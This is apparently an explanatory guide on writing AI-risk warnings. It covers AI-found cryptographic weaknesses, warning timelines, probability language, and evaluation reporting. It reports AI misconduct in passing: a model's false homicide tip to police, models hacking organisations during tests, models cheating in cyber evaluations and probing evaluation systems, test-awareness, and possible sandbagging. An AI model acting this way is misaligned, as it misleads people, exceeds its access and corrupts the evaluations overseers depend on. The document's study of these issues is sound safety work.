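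A threat to a single crop affects a fairly clear set of growers, while a weakness in encryption could affect too many systems to list. Paoletto explains in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that cryptography protects bank logins, phone calls and Wi-Fi networks, and helps to secure cars and electrical grids.

### The cryptography disclosures of December 2026

Describing a mechanism in detail can help an attacker as much as a defender. AI companies and the US government faced this problem in late 2026. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

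On 2 December, the White House's cyber office (ONCD), the NSA, and CISA publicly announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies judged that these did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA urged the owners of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, meaning algorithms designed to withstand a future quantum computer.

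In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, so they had always existed. The companies said the findings did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and posed no immediate threat to the public. They planned to move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier. They did not name the algorithms, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

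System owners could learn from this that they should move to the new standards, which did not share the weaknesses, but not which of their present algorithms to replace first. The NSA's guidance was a little more specific. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the NSA told operators to find and remove several encryption methods, including some widely used to secure websites, but did not say that anyone had broken or weakened them. The agency also suggested larger versions of established algorithms as a stopgap for systems that could not yet move.

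Experts began to guess at the rest. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, collected some of their attempts:

- Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, had received a private briefing. He advised people to assume that the problem affected both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the two methods that do most of the work of encryption on the web.
- Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a respected cryptography library, studied which algorithms the NSA's guidance flagged. He inferred that the discovery might be an attack on common elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer.
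- Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the advisories.

A list of recommended actions is itself a clue to the weakness, so the mechanism may not stay secret for long once the list is public. If Valsorda inferred it correctly from the document, a hostile government could have done the same. He could also be wrong, in which case owners who followed his reasoning may be replacing the wrong thing first.

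Soghoian worries that frightened organisations will rush the change and take down important systems. Withholding detail carries that risk, though publishing everything could do more harm. The maker of a program can often fix an ordinary software flaw and send the fix to its customers, but a flaw in the mathematics requires every organisation that uses the algorithm to replace it. Even after replacing it, a bank cannot re-encrypt messages that someone else has already copied. The NSA warned, in an announcement quoted in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026), that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later.

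### Pausing research and withholding details

The New York Times reported that the NSA had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop the research itself, with any further work going to a small team coordinating closely with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). VandeHei says it is unclear whether all the companies complied. Reuters' sources said Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused such work, Anthropic since October (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking*). The joint statement does not mention a pause.

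*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues for separating the decision to disclose a discovery carefully from the decision to slow research. Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for foundational work on cryptography, considers careful disclosure essential when a discovery could threaten systems in use and people need time to assess and fix the problem. She views slowing the research differently, because cryptographers trust an algorithm only after many people have openly tried to break it, and no one can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. The article discloses that Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

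The argument is convincing if a rival could find the weakness unaided, but less so if the rival would have to steal it. VandeHei reports that US intelligence officials feared such theft by China. Stopping the research would leave less to steal, but defenders would remain unaware of weaknesses that others may find. Anthropic and OpenAI cite Goldwasser in defence of their testing, and say they have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. Continuing to test with these protections seems better than stopping if the security is good enough, but outsiders cannot judge whether it is. Whoever writes the warning can decide how much to disclose about a weakness they have already found without settling the dispute over research.

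### What to make public and what to restrict

Anthropic had published other cryptographic findings in full. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and on a reduced version of AES, a common cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

In November Anthropic had results on lattices, the mathematical structures behind some of the post-quantum standards. It first shared them with members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), outside cryptographers who advise on how to disclose a break and communicate with those affected. When Anthropic published two weeks later, CIRG had its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) ready. The assessment named the two standards to which the new attack applied and explained that the attack needed far more computation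 than older ones, which were already impractical. It also recommended that organisations continue moving to the new standards and choose the highest security level each application could support. Readers therefore learned the mechanism, the affected assets and the recommended action together, from a result that no attacker could use.

When an attacker could use the mechanism, the sender needs two versions of the warning. Intelligence agencies prepare a less sensitive version of an intelligence product so that more people can see it. Hersman recommends this practice, called the "tear line", for AI threats. For a hypothetical weakness in a widely used encryption algorithm, a sender might divide the material like this.

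| Part of the warning | Public version | Restricted version |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | What an attacker could do, such as read private messages | How the attack works and how much computation it needs |
| Affected assets | The broad family of algorithms to replace, and which alternatives are safe | The exact algorithms and key sizes, and the products most at risk |
| Evidence | Who has checked the finding | A demonstration or proof that the recipient can check |
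| Action | Where to move, and which kinds of system to move first | Temporary measures that would reveal the weakness if published |
| Missing detail | What the sender is withholding, and why | What the sender still does not know |

The restricted version should go to people who need the detail to check the finding or fix the problem. They should not have to take the sender's word for it. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that a complete attack is easy to verify because the sender can share the code for anyone to run, as with the attack on a weaker version of HAWK. A result that only makes an attack somewhat faster is harder to check. A computer can check a formal proof, but experts still have to check that the theorem states the right thing.

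Even in a restricted version, Hersman would have companies share only findings about a model's capabilities and signs of suspicious use, not identifiable user logs or proprietary information. The law can also be an obstacle, especially in biology. Export controls may expose a laboratory to penalties for passing on weapons-related findings, which makes silence safer for the company. A sender with such a finding needs legal advice on who may receive it before writing the detailed version.

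The choice of recipient also needs care because the NSA both protects American systems and breaks codes, so it could gain from a weakness that stays secret. Reuters' sources said that one proposal would give the agency a first look at significant findings. Sending the restricted version to NIST or independent cryptographers as well would get it to people with less to gain from secrecy.

Unlike the joint statement, the public version in the table names the broad family of algorithms. That would tell rival researchers where to look, but by 5 December it would probably have revealed little, because the government was already telling everyone to replace certain algorithms and Prince had publicly named both main families. Before publishing, a sender can test the wording on an expert in the field and a system owner, neither of whom has been briefed. The expert can try to work out the withheld detail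 from the text, and the system owner can say which machine they would change first.

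## Stating how much time there is

A system owner who knows which machine to change first also needs to know how soon to change it. "Urgent" doesn't answer that, and a date helps only if the sender explains what happens on it. Four dates and one duration matter:

- when the event happened or the capability appeared
- when someone detected it
- when the recipient heard about it
- when harm becomes possible
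- how long the response will take.

If a developer writes "Our model got into your server in July", the server's owner may assume the developer has known since July. The developer should also say when it detected the intrusion, because the owner will want to know whether the delay came from slow detection or slow reporting.

### The false tip to Philadelphia police

In July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip on a website where Philadelphia police collect information about unsolved murders. "I may have information regarding this case," it wrote, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) dates the tip to 18 July, citing a local television station. Hoefer says Anthropic detected it in late September, and CBS News' *Philadelphia police say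 website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that the company told the police on 7 October.

Detection therefore took about ten weeks, and telling the police took another one or two. Harm was possible from the day the tip arrived, since a detective could have started work on it the next morning. Responding would have taken minutes, because the police only had to discard the tip. The tip does not seem to have diverted police resources, but if it had, a warning in late September would have come too late to prevent it.

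Hoefer describes several reforms that followed Anthropic's October disclosures. They would shorten different delays.

| Reform | Delay it would shorten | Likely effect on a case like this |
|---|---|---|
| Developers disclose incidents immediately | Detection to notification | Saves one or two weeks |
| The federal government sets up a reporting process | Detection to notification | Saves a few days at most, and only if officials quickly pass the report to the city's police |
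| Developers keep tamper-resistant logs of what agents do | Event to detection, if someone reviews the logs promptly | Could save most of the ten weeks |
| Developers share near-misses | Event to detection in later cases | Does nothing for the first case, but shows other developers what to look for |

A legal reporting deadline that starts at detection has the same limit as immediate disclosure, because it does nothing about the first ten weeks.

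Break-ins by Anthropic's models during hacking tests followed a similar pattern. The earliest of the three incidents it disclosed in July dated to April, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. Anthropic identified all three the day after its transcript review began and notified the affected organisations three days later, so only four days passed between the start of the review and the notifications.

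The review also missed an incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the first scan covered roughly 141,000 transcripts but left out a set in which the model also had internet access. In August, the company came across that set and found a break-in from January. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. A sender who has searched only some of the records should therefore write "the earliest case we have found" rather than "the first case".

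### How testing delays detection

If nobody has used a capability yet, the logs contain no incident, so detection depends on testing. Suppose a developer tests its models every 12 weeks and a dangerous capability is equally likely to appear at any point between tests. Even with a perfect test, the developer will notice the capability an average of six weeks after it appears.

Real tests also miss dangers. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, model how this delays testers in noticing that an AI system has crossed a danger threshold. They place all dangers on a single scale and rank the tests by the severity of danger each can detect. In their model, a test may miss a danger but never gives a false alarm. The testers' estimate is the highest level that any test detects, so it can be too low but not too high.

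Each part of the scale has a "test sensitivity", the rate at which tests detect dangers there. If the sensitivity is a constant *k*, and the system is now *d* steps past the threshold, the chance that testers have not noticed the crossing is:

P(not noticed) = e^(−*k* × *d*)

If the sensitivity varies, the total sensitivity between the threshold and the system's true level replaces *k* × *d*.

In the paper's first illustration, the scale runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is at 5, and AI systems become one step more dangerous in each period. The better set of tests detects the crossing after an average of 0.5 periods. A set with a quarter of the sensitivity takes an average of 1.5 periods and has a just under 10% chance of never detecting it. Sensitivities of 2 and 0.5 reproduce these figures. With those values, when the system is one step past the threshold, the chance that the crossing is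 still undetected is 14% with the better tests and 61% with the weaker ones.

Bova and colleagues then suppose that the testers lack the resources to write tests for severe dangers, so that sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6. The chance that the weaker set of tests misses the crossing altogether rises to about 40%. If the threshold is above level 6, both sets miss it more than 80% of the time. The average delay barely reflects these misses because it counts only the crossings that testers eventually notice, and for the weaker set it even falls from 1.5 periods to 1.27.

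Biased estimates make this worse, because testers who have underestimated past systems will aim their next tests too low, and the errors add up. If they also test only a few of the jumps in capability, a system can go well past the threshold between tests. Some models may also underperform on purpose when they recognise a test.

The model can't supply a date for a warning because it measures delays in steps of AI progress, not weeks, and its numbers are illustrative. It leaves out false alarms, and it puts hacking, deception and weapons knowledge on one scale, although a system may be strong in one and weak in another. Bova and colleagues found it hard to infer the sensitivity of real tests from published evaluations from two testing organisations. They also say their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice.

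In a warning, "Our tests first detected this ability on 7 December" is better than "The model gained this ability on 7 December", because the model may have had the ability before the tests detected it. The sender should also say when it last ran the same tests without detecting the ability. The model could have gained it at any time after that, or earlier if those tests missed it.

### Calculating usable warning time

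Usable warning time is what remains after everyone has done the necessary work:

usable warning time = time until harm − (time to check + time to send + time to respond)

The invented developer that wants to warn 12 hospitals needs to estimate when criminals, who do not have its model, could get a comparable one. It could base this estimate on open-weight models, because anyone can download and run them and their developers can't take them back. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry estimated the gap between open-weight and closed models in October 2026 for the research group Epoch AI. The best open-weight model on Epoch's index of hacking ability, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months (about 26 to 30 weeks) earlier.

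Suppose the developer gets its test result on 7 December 2026, the day it releases the model. The other times in the table are assumptions, and the hospitals would have to supply their own patching time.

| | Six-month lag | Seven-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| Until criminals could have a comparable model | 26 weeks | 30 weeks |
| Checking the result | −3 | −3 |
| Writing and sending the warning | −1 | −1 |
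| Patching the hospitals' servers | −12 | −12 |
| **Usable warning time** | **10 weeks** | **14 weeks** |

The hospitals' security director can spend ten weeks deciding and still finish patching before the earlier date. If the developer had detected the ability six weeks after release, the director would have only four weeks to decide. With a lag of four months, or about 17 weeks, the director would have one week to decide after prompt detection. With that lag and late detection, the hospitals would finish patching five weeks late even if they started immediately.

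A negative result means the full response cannot finish in time, so the sender should put a faster partial measure first, such as limiting which computers can connect to the servers. The developer could also send a preliminary warning while still checking the result, so the hospitals can start listing their servers.

Publishing a security fix can bring the harm forward. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested GLM-5.3 on fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users of its Firefox browser. The model worked out the flaws from the fixes and built working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. Once a fix is public, attackers may need days rather than months to build an attack, so a hospital that takes 12 weeks to install the fix could be exposed for most of that time. The developer should ask the software's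 maker when it will publish each fix and when users will receive it.

### Why the lag is only a rough guide

How far open-weight models lag behind the frontier depends on what researchers measure. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag in cyber ability at four to seven months for two open-weight models released before GLM-5.3, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated on 3 December that the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind on general ability, while Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. A sender should use a measure close to the danger in the warning, which for the hospitals is hacking.

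A particular ability can also spread faster than an overall score suggests. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview as the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own. GLM-5.3 came out roughly four months later, in August, and Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that it was also strong at this. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but their finding fits with the Firefox attacks.

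Theft could eliminate the lag, because a thief would have the developer's own model and would not need to wait for an open-weight one. A reliable way around the released model's safeguards would have much the same effect.

Testing before release can lengthen the warning time. If the developer had found the ability eight weeks before release, the usable warning time could have been eight weeks longer, for a total of 18 to 22 weeks. Fasano and colleagues report that defenders used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software during Anthropic's limited release of the model. But holding a model back doesn't stop rival developers from building their own, so the extra time is useful only if defenders start work immediately.

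The lag is also an estimate of when a tool will be available, not of when anyone will use it. Criminals may take months to adopt a new model, or may never attack these hospitals. The developer should still plan around the date of availability, since it cannot know how long criminals will wait.

### Why a warning needs a review date

A warning that was accurate in December may be badly out of date by summer. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), written for the testing organisation METR, estimates that AI time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. At that pace, the horizon grows by about 40% in eight weeks and more than triples in six months.

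METR's tasks mostly involve software, and a doubled time horizon does not make a model twice as dangerous. But a sender who writes "current models cannot complete the whole attack without help" should expect readers to rely on that sentence long after it stops being true. The warning should give the date of the evidence and the date the sender will review it. Eight weeks seems a reasonable interval for a claim about what models can do. A claim about an unpatched flaw should instead expire when someone fixes the flaw.

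The sender should also explain what happens if the review date passes without news. Otherwise, a recipient may take silence to mean the danger is over.

### Giving a window instead of a predicted date

Intelligence analysts have long faced pressure to name the day of an attack. In *Strategic Warning*, Grabo argues that a warning should not depend on knowing the date. The attacker chooses it, tells few people and can change it at the last moment, even after the forces are ready. An analyst who waits until the date is clear may therefore warn too late, and if a predicted date passes without an attack, the next warning will be harder to get accepted. It is better to warn that an attack is likely as soon as the evidence supports it, and to treat the timing as a separate and less certain judgment.

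In the Korean War, the committee's warning came 11 days before China's offensive, which was enough time for UN forces to halt their advance even without knowing the date. Israel's plan in 1973 depended on 48 hours' notice, which it did not get.

A recipient with a budget and a staff rota needs some idea of time, and a warning without one is easy to put off. AI developers are in a somewhat better position to give one than the intelligence analysts Grabo wrote about. Open-weight models are released publicly, with no attempt to hide the timing from defenders, so the time earlier capabilities took to reach them gives some basis for estimating when a new one will spread. Criminals still choose when to attack, so the developer can give a window for the capability and leave the attack undated.

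If it finishes checking and sends the warning on 4 January 2027, the passage on timing might read:

> We expect criminal groups to be able to download a model with this ability between early June and early July 2027. We cannot predict whether or when they will attack you. They could get it sooner if someone steals our model or finds a reliable way around its safeguards. An open-weight model that completes 12 or more of our 25 exercises before March would also suggest an earlier date. If patching takes you 12 weeks, you would need to start by 15 March to finish by early June. We will test the newest open-weight models and write to you again by 1 March. If you do not hear from us, treat these dates as unreliable and the danger as continuing.

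The 15 March date is based on the early end of the window. A director who planned around the middle would gain about two weeks to decide, but the hospitals might still be patching when the first criminals had the model. The developer used its judgment to set the threshold at 12 exercises, which is twice what its previous model completed and two-thirds of the new model's 18. It chose that number so that the hospitals would hear about a fast-improving open-weight model before it caught up with the new model.

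## Stating how likely the harm is and how good the evidence is

The invented developer told the hospitals that it "expects" criminal groups to be able to download a comparable model by early July. One security director might take that to mean a 60% chance and another 95%. Neither could tell whether the developer based the estimate on years of data or one afternoon's calculation. A warning should state how likely the harm is and how confident the sender is in that estimate.

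### Likelihood and confidence

Likelihood is the estimated probability that the harm will occur, which is roughly what the "certainty" field in a public emergency alert records. Confidence is how good the evidence for that estimate is. Either can be high while the other is low.

If the hospitals keep their backup disks unplugged in a locked room and an engineer has just checked every one, the director can say with high confidence that the chance an intruder on the network could erase them is below 5%. If the developer finds a gap in its access logs and an anonymous post from someone claiming to have a copy of its model, it might put the chance of theft at 70%, but with low confidence.

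The director can stop worrying about the disks. In the second case, one more piece of evidence could move the estimate to 10% or 95%, so the developer should look for that evidence at once and meanwhile take precautions that are easy to reverse. If the developer had described both dangers as a "moderate risk", nobody could have told them apart.

In its risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic judged the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". "Very low" is vague, since it could mean one chance in a hundred or one in a million, and for a catastrophe those would call for very different precautions. Anthropic also disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes, which it did not think posed significant safety risks at that level of capability. The errors mainly reduce confidence in Anthropic's judgment, because a company with faulty monitoring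 has weaker grounds for any estimate.

The sender also has to say which event the probability refers to. The hospitals are harmed only if criminals get a capable model, attack these hospitals, gain administrator access and then lock the records. If each step has a 70% chance once the previous one has happened, the chance of all four is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24%. A developer could truthfully call each step "likely" and leave the director believing that the harm is likely too.

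### Kent's odds and ICD 203

Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's Office of National Estimates, tried to get analysts to agree on what words like "possible" and "almost certainly" meant. *Words of Estimative Probability* (Kent, 1964) describes a briefing officer making three statements about an aerial photograph: it shows a new airfield with a 10,000-foot runway, the airfield is "almost certainly" military, and it is "possible" that its owners will turn it into a base for strategic bombers. The first statement is close to a plain fact and the second is a judgement with fairly clear odds, but a listener can do little with the third.

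Kent had learned this from a 1951 estimate that called an attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". When a State Department official asked what that meant, Kent said the odds were about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official had assumed they were much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the sentence what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

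Kent proposed five terms between certainty and impossibility:

- almost certain: 93%, give or take about 6 points
- probable: 75%, give or take about 12
- chances about even: 50%, give or take about 10
- probably not: 30%, give or take about 10
- almost certainly not: 7%, give or take about 5.

Many colleagues disliked the scheme, and the CIA later added a note to the essay conceding that Kent's efforts to quantify such judgements "did not prevail". The US Director of National Intelligence returned to the idea in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), a 2015 analytic standard that gives analysts two sets of words for seven ranges of probability.

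| Term | Alternative | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

ICD 203 also forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. A hurried reader of "We have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" may remember only "high" and "attack". An analyst should instead write "An attack is unlikely. We have high confidence in this judgement because two independent sources support it."

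The scale works badly for catastrophes because its lowest range doesn't go below 1%. It has no term for a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster, so a sender who thinks the risk is that low should give the figure.

### How readers interpret the words

Surveys and experiments match Kent's experience. *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* (Wark) reports a survey for the CIA's in-house journal that found general agreement on "probable" and its near equivalents, but much disagreement about other expressions. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999) describes an experiment in which 23 NATO officers who were used to reading intelligence reports gave a percentage for each of several sentences that differed only in their expression of probability. The officers agreed fairly well on "better than even" but differed widely on most of the rest.

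Readers also tend to interpret extreme probability statements as less extreme than intended. Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014), in *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements around the World*, gave sentences from climate reports to 25 samples of people in 24 countries. The readers took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the climate scientists intended, so they read "very likely" as a lower probability and "very unlikely" as a higher one. Adding numerical ranges to the words brought their interpretations closer to the intended ones.

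Readers are much more likely to interpret a probability term as intended when its numeric range appears beside it in the sentence. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal Probabilities*, tested the ICD 203 terms on 924 people online. One group read the terms alone, a second could click through to the full table, a third could see the range by moving the mouse over a term, and a fourth had the range in brackets in the sentence, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)". Interpretations matched the standard 32% of the time with the terms alone and 66% with the brackets. The clickable table and the pop-up ranges made no substantial difference.

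The participants were members of the public, and a security director who reads warnings every week may do better. But brackets add only a few characters, so there is little reason to leave them out. Even with brackets, about a third of the interpretations did not match the intended meaning, so a sender who can speak to the recipient should ask what they took the number to mean.

### What a success or a failure shows

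In the developer's test, the new model completed 18 of 25 exercises, or 72%. This figure estimates how often the model would complete similar exercises under the same conditions. It does not estimate the probability that criminals will harm a hospital, or the share of such warnings that turn out to be true. With only 25 exercises, the estimate is rough, and its 95% confidence interval (calculated by the Wilson method) is about 52% to 86%. For the previous model, which completed 6, the interval is about 12% to 43%. The two intervals don't overlap, so the improvement is very unlikely to be due to chance.

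A success is fairly strong evidence that a model can do a task under the test conditions, provided that it didn't cheat. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that AISI looked for cheating by five leading models in its cyber tests and found it in all five. Few acknowledged it when questioned. AISI treats its counts as lower bounds because its monitor may miss some attempts. In one test that a configuration error had made impossible, the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. Someone therefore has to read the transcripts before counting a success. Finding the answer file is not evidence that a model can break into a hospital's computer systems, though it may be evidence of something else worth a warning.

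A high score on an easy test is also weak evidence. Epoch AI found that models now score above human experts on most public multiple-choice tests of biological risk, with many close to the maximum, so another high score on such a test adds little to what a health ministry already knows.

A failed test is harder to interpret than a passed one, because the model may have been able to do the task. The testers may have written poor prompts or given it too little time or too few tools, or the model may have refused. SecureBio, which builds biology tests for AI models, found that two models refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in some of its test sets, and it corrects their scores for this. A criminal who got around the refusals could use the model's real ability.

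The result also applies only to the version tested. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) describes a simulated network attack that no model had completed until about a month after Mythos Preview's launch, when a newer version of the model completed it in 3 of 10 attempts.

OpenAI runs its capability tests at maximum reasoning effort "to get an upper bound of capabilities". This avoids the false reassurance that testing at lower effort can give, but the bound holds only for the prompts and tools that OpenAI tried. In its report on an earlier model, o3, the company described evaluations as a lower bound on what a model might do. It is safer for a warning to treat test results that way.

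If a model fails the same task 25 times out of 25, it is accurate to write that the model failed every attempt, but not that it cannot do the task. Its true success rate could still be as high as 11% (at the usual 95% confidence level), and an attacker who could make 20 independent attempts at that rate would have about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once.

### When the model recognises the test

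A model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently than it would in use. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends, in 96% of cases.

How much a pass should lower testers' estimate of the danger depends on whether the model behaves differently when it suspects a test. Suppose testers start with a 20% estimate that a model would act dangerously in real use. Their test exposes a dangerous model nine times out of ten if the model behaves as it would in real use, and it never flags a safe one. If suspicion doesn't change the model's behaviour, a pass lowers the estimate to about 2%. If a dangerous model would behave well in the 96% of cases where it suspects a test, a pass lowers the estimate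 only to about 19%. If it would behave well in half of those cases, the estimate falls to about 12%.

Nobody has established which of these is closest to the truth. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, describes AISI's result as the model considering whether it is being evaluated. A model can do that without concluding that it is, or without acting on the thought. Anthropic's own audits provide some evidence of an effect. Reviewers with tools for reading a model's internal states judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that Anthropic barely estimated how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or whether the behaviour became better or worse. The 43% and AISI's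 96% come from different tests and measure different things, so a sender shouldn't combine them.

Bad behaviour in a test remains strong evidence. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran simulated versions of the exercise in which Mythos 5 had targeted real people. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They advise testers to treat such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model has reasoned that nothing is real.

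A model may hide what it can do during a capability test. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) reports that, up to December 2025, AISI had found that models could sometimes underperform on purpose when prompted to, but had found no evidence that they did so spontaneously. That evidence is a year old and covers weaker models. A sender who reports a failed test should say whether anyone looked for signs that the model recognised the test, and state lower confidence if nobody did.

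### What STREAM asks developers to disclose

A recipient can discount a weak test only if the sender describes how it was run. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups, and 23 experts in government, industry, universities and civil society commented on it during its development.

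| Group | What the report should disclose | What a reader can judge from it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The actor and capability of concern, the scores that would rule the capability in or out, a sample question | Whether the test has much to do with the harm |
| Construction and grading | Number and type of questions, who wrote and checked the answers, how graders scored them | Whether the score is reliable |
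| Elicitation | Model version, active safeguards, prompts, tools and time limits | Whether a low score could come from a weak attempt |
| Performance | Average or best scores, uncertainty, number of runs, results under other conditions | Whether a difference could be chance |
| Baseline | How human experts did, or why there is no comparison | What the score means in human terms |
| Interpretation | The conclusion, what would have changed it, likely improvement soon, time spent considering the results, disagreements | Whether the conclusion follows from the results |

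Some details could help an attacker. A developer can leave these out of the warning without losing credibility if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government testing institute, and publishes that body's statement about them.

Under STREAM, a report should state what each score would mean and whether the developer decided this before the test. In one example, a fictional developer registers in advance that a score below 60%, the level of human novices, would be strong evidence against expert-level skill at laboratory troubleshooting. A score of 60% or more would be only weak evidence of that skill, because multiple-choice questions are easier than real laboratory work. A low score is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to get a high one, so readers also need details of how the testers elicited the model's performance.

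The developer should also state which results would have led it to a different overall conclusion. The example lists five such results, including a 30-point improvement in novices' performance, any three of which would have raised the model's risk level. Without such a list, a company could explain away each worrying score as it came in.

STREAM is a reporting standard and does not measure safety. A developer could meet every criterion while describing a badly designed test of a dangerous model, though readers would then be able to see the problem.

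Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard, which all three had helped to write, to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some criteria are alternatives, so at most 23 apply to any one test. Each of 16 criteria was at least partly met by at least one report, and 8 of those were fully met by at least one. No report even partly met the other 7, which included sample questions, full details of elicitation and the results that would have overturned the conclusion. Individual tests met fewer criteria than the reports did together. The best-documented test in the Gemini report met 5 of 19 applicable criteria at least partly, and the best in the Opus 4 report met 11 of 23.

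The omissions changed what readers could conclude. Google DeepMind compared Gemini with its own earlier models but not with people. When Reed and colleagues added the human scores, Gemini was ahead of experts on three of six tests and plausibly level with them on the rest. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a version of a virology test with one correct answer per question. A health ministry with only that result would have thought o3 was no better at virology than o1. On the harder version, where a model must pick every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%.

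Reed and colleagues acknowledge that others could grade the reports differently. They chose companies that were already among the most open, so the industry as a whole was probably doing worse. But the reports date from spring 2025, and the researchers had the impression that reporting was getting more detailed, so the grades may not apply to reports on current models.

### The objection that numbers give false precision

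Many analysts resist giving a percentage because it can make a judgement look like a measurement. Nobody has a long enough record of AI-enabled attacks on hospitals to calculate one. A director who reads "65%" may also trust the figure more than the developer would.

However, a word hides the same uncertainty, and the reader may also be unsure what the word means. Vague words can also lose information. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) rounded 888,328 forecasts of world events to match common verbal expressions, including those in ICD 203. The rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate. The forecasters had answered questions with clear outcomes and learned how they had done. People who warn about new AI capabilities can seldom do this, so they may benefit less from fine distinctions.

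*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested the worry about readers in survey experiments with national security professionals. Those who received numerical estimates were less willing to support risky actions and more interested in gathering further information. But when the professionals made their own estimates, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially the poorer forecasters. The objection therefore applies more to the sender than to the reader, and a second person should check the number before it goes out.

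A number can also settle a decision when a word is too vague. If patching early costs the hospitals £200,000 and would prevent a £2 million loss, it is worth doing when the chance of that loss is above 10%. The director can't judge this from "very unlikely", which covers 5% to 20%, but can from "10% to 20%". Such a range is usually the best answer to the objection, as long as the sender makes it as wide as their real uncertainty and says where it came from. Even a rough estimate such as "between 5% and 60%, and mostly guesswork" is more useful than a confident "possible".

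### A confidence statement for the hospitals

The developer knows too little about the hospitals or the criminals to estimate the chance of an attack, so it gives a probability range for one step in the chain. It starts from the 72% test score and widens the range downwards because the hospitals' staff may catch an intruder. The range overlaps three ICD 203 terms, so the developer states it only in numbers.

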